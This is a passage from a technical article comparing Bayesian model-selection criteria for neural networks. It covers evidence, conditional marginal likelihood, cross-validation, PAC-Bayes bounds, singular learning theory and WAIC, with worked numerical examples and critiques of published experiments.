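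The most practical tests used *deep kernel learning*, in which a neural network transforms the inputs of a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions). Practitioners usually train the network's weights by maximising the evidence, but Lotfi and colleagues maximised the conditional version. For estimating head poses in photographs of new people, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.12 to 0.066 with one kernel and from 0.10 to 0.076 with another. In a transfer task from one set of handwritten characters to another, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 75.3% and from 75.1% to 76.0% with two kernels, and fell slightly, from 76.0% to 75.6%, with a third. On ordinary regression tasks, the advantage shrank as the datasets grew.

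For image classifiers the score is harder to compute. Lotfi and colleagues trained each network on 80% of the training data and fitted a Laplace approximation. They then shrank its covariance by a factor, typically between 10 and 1000, chosen for accuracy on another 5%, and computed the score on the remaining 15%. The score correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior precision they tried, but the largest convolutional networks were outliers because they were accurate but overconfident. Rescaling their confidence brought them closer to the trend.

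A later reply, the ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*, reports an error in the first version of these experiments. The code scored each held-out point separately and averaged the results, which gives an ordinary validation loss, whereas the conditional marginal likelihood scores all the held-out points jointly. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sampled networks. One gives two labels probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging the networks' predictions separately for each label gives 0.5 for each, so the product is 0.25. The joint probability is only 0.09, because neither network predicts both labels well.

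Lotfi and colleagues corrected the code and reran the experiment. They replied that the error affected one panel of one figure, that the corrected result was qualitatively the same, and that most of their experiments were exact. They also reported that the validation loss was a worse guide than the conditional marginal likelihood, but the blog's author pointed out that they had used the validation loss of the single trained network. The validation loss of the averaged predictions, which the original code had computed by accident, tracked test accuracy better than the corrected score did. In their extended paper, Lotfi and colleagues describe the two as similarly correlated with accuracy.

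The blog's author also overlaid the published plots and found that, for the convolutional networks, the corrected score nearly coincided with the trained network's validation loss. If so, the Laplace samples capture little of the dependence between held-out points, and the score adds little information beyond the validation loss. Raising the number of samples from 20 to 100 made almost no difference. The experiments don't establish that the score has an advantage over held-out loss for classifiers. The case for it is stronger in deep kernel learning, where the score is exact and its gradient can tune thousands of weights at once.

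Dropping the early terms doesn't guarantee a good choice either. The same author fitted three Bayesian linear regressions, with different priors and noise levels, to data with 64 features and up to 500 examples. The evidence did not identify the best predictor, and the conditional score, computed on the second half of the data given the first, identified it only after about four fifths of the examples had arrived.

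### Cross-validation and PAC-Bayes bounds

Defenders of the evidence can point out that it already measures prediction. Fong and Holmes (2020), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that it is equivalent to a form of cross-validation. Let S(p) be the average log probability that the model gives to a held-out point after training on the other n − p points, averaged over every way of holding out p of the n. If the order of the data does not matter, then

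log p(y) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

S(1) is the leave-one-out cross-validation score, and S(n) scores the prior alone, with no training data. Fong and Holmes also proved that the log predictive probability is the only scoring rule that makes this kind of cross-validation coherent.

The identity supports both sides, because the evidence is a predictive score but gives every training-set size equal weight. With 100 data points, half of its terms come from models trained on fewer than 50. That weighting is right for a system that must predict from the start and keeps learning, but for a network that trains once and then stays fixed, only the terms from the largest training sets matter. Fong and Holmes suggest starting the sum after a preparatory phase, for example 10% or 50% of the data, when the prior is vague or the model is wrong.

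PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of randomly drawn parameters, supplies another link. Pascal Germain and colleagues showed in 2016 that, if the loss on each data point lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average test loss of a parameter setting drawn from the posterior is at most

a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) · [ 1 − e^a · (p(y) δ)^(1/n) ].

Higher evidence gives a smaller guaranteed upper bound on the test loss. For example, with losses between 0 and 1, a thousand data points, a log evidence of −500 and δ = 0.05 (here δ is a probability, not the prior precision), the bound is 0.625.

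Lotfi and colleagues answer that the bound gives only a weak guarantee for a model with low evidence, but the model may still predict well. The bound also concerns a single random draw, whereas Bayesian prediction averages over many, and it holds only for a model fixed before seeing the data. Comparing k models requires replacing δ by δ/k. For 25 architectures, this raises the bound in the example only from 0.625 to 0.628, so this last objection matters little when the list is short.

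It matters much more for continuous tuning, where the number of candidates is unlimited. Lotfi and colleagues used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units as the mean function of a Gaussian process, and chose the network's weights by maximising the evidence on 50 data points. The model fitted those points but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them. Because the weights were part of the prior, the evidence did not penalise their flexibility.

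### Bayesian prediction in singular networks

Singular learning theory relates evidence to prediction more precisely. After n data points, the average excess test loss of Bayesian prediction equals the average increase in the evidence penalty from one more point. The penalty grows as λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient, and Murfet and colleagues use its slope to derive an excess loss of λ/n.

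The evidence also depends on terms that stay bounded as n grows, and these can reverse a ranking based on the slope alone. Suppose two networks can both reproduce the truth. One has a penalty of 5 log n, and the other has 2 log n + 30 because its prior gives little probability to the good parameters. At n = 1000 the penalties are 34.5 and 43.8, so the evidence favours the first network by 9.3 nats. But the second predicts better, with an excess test loss of about 0.002 compared with 0.005 for the first. The evidence favours the second network only above about 22,000 data points.

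The excess loss is λ/n for predictions averaged over the posterior and C/n for a single set of trained weights. C is generally larger than λ in a singular model, and both equal d/2 in a regular model.

Murfet and colleagues tested this on small ReLU networks with three inputs and three outputs. They trained the whole network, froze the early layers, and used Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) to sample either the last layer or the last two, which contain 18 weights. The table gives the fitted slope of excess test loss against 1/n when a network of the same architecture generated the data, and a lower slope is better.

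| Hidden layers in the frozen part | Activation between the last two layers | Trained weights | MCMC, last layer | MCMC, last two layers | Laplace, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10.7 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 2,155 |
| 5 | none | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2,039 |
| 1 | ReLU | 5.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1,121 |
| 5 | ReLU | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1,416 |

Even sampling only the last layer gave better predictions than the trained weights every time. This also held for small-batch training and for data that the network could not reproduce exactly, although the published tables for two of those settings contain identical figures. Laplace's approximation over both layers failed altogether because the Hessian was degenerate.

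The last column is not good evidence against Laplace's method. With the earlier layers frozen, the output is linear in the last layer's weights, and the noise and prior are Gaussian. Laplace's method is exact for such models, so it should nearly match MCMC. A several-hundredfold gap therefore points to a fault in the implementation, perhaps in the scale of the covariance, rather than to rank loss.

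The MCMC results support averaging over the posterior, but they don't show whether the evidence would have chosen the best of the four architectures, because Murfet and colleagues did not compare their evidences.

### How much credit a dead region receives

Rank loss gives the choice of prior another effect on the evidence, because a dead region contributes in proportion to its prior probability. Choosing a zero-centred Gaussian prior for its link to weight decay also fixes that probability.

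This example again uses the unit f(x) = a · max(0, wx), with noise σ = 0.01 and a first measurement of 0 at x = 1. The prior on a and on the size of w is still the standard normal one, but w is now negative with probability q, which is ½ under the standard prior. The second measurement, also 0, is at x = −1, where the unit is on exactly when it is off at x = 1.

| Probability q that the unit is off at x = 1 | Evidence for 0 at x = 1 | Predictive density for 0 at x = −1 | Product | Evidence if the first measurement is 1 |
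|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36.1 | 1.9 | 68.0 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 20.8 | 3.3 | 68.0 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 12.3 | 68.0 | 0.121 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 32.6 | 68.0 | 0.133 |

After one measurement, the evidence for q = 0.5 is ten times that for q = 0.01, but the prior with q = 0.01 predicts the second measurement ten times better. The evidence is exact, yet it ranks the priors in the wrong order for the next prediction. A unit that is off at x = 1 fits the first measurement whatever a and w are, so that measurement doesn't constrain them, and the unit can output almost anything at x = −1. The joint evidence for both measurements is the same for every q.

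In a network without biases, tuning the prior's variance can't change q, because the sign of w doesn't depend on its scale. The prior on a bias can change q. If the bias has a normal prior with variance 1, moving its mean from 0 to 2 lowers the probability that the unit is off at x = 1 from 50% to 7.9%. Two priors that look equally innocuous can therefore lead to very different evidence for a degenerate network.

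### Criteria that target prediction directly

Sumio Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), from 2010, estimates the test loss of Bayesian prediction without held-out data. It is a companion to WBIC, which estimates the evidence:

WAIC = −Σᵢ log( posterior average of p(yᵢ | θ) ) + Σᵢ Vᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the variance of log p(yᵢ | θ) over the posterior. It requires samples from the ordinary posterior, and for large n it agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation, including in singular models that satisfy Watanabe's conditions.

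Null directions don't affect the score because they don't change p(yᵢ | θ). For the line with the redundant slope θ₁ + θ₂, the second sum is about 1, the same as with a single slope. Widening a vague prior also hardly changes the score. The dead unit is still a problem, because if every training input is positive, neither WAIC nor cross-validation tests what the network does at x = −1.

Predictive criteria can fail to find the true model. When two regular models differ only by one unnecessary parameter, a penalty of about 1 per parameter, as in WAIC, selects the larger model about 16% of the time, however much data there is. The BIC penalty of ½ log n does so 0.9% of the time at n = 1000, and ever more rarely as n grows. Selecting the larger model harms prediction only slightly, since the extra parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected loss. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out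 Cross-Validation for Model Selection* describes a compromise for cases where one of the candidates is true. It scores each model against the average of all the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and like the evidence, it selects the true model in the long run.

In 2026, Hu and Hodgkinson objected that WAIC, like WBIC, assumes a small model and many data points. They defend the noise-free evidence partly with a PAC-Bayes bound, in which they equate the divergence between posterior and prior with minus the log evidence. That step omits the average log-likelihood, which grows without limit as the noise vanishes. In their linear models, exact fits have zero prior probability, so the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The correlation between their score and test error is better support, but they measured it only in linear models.
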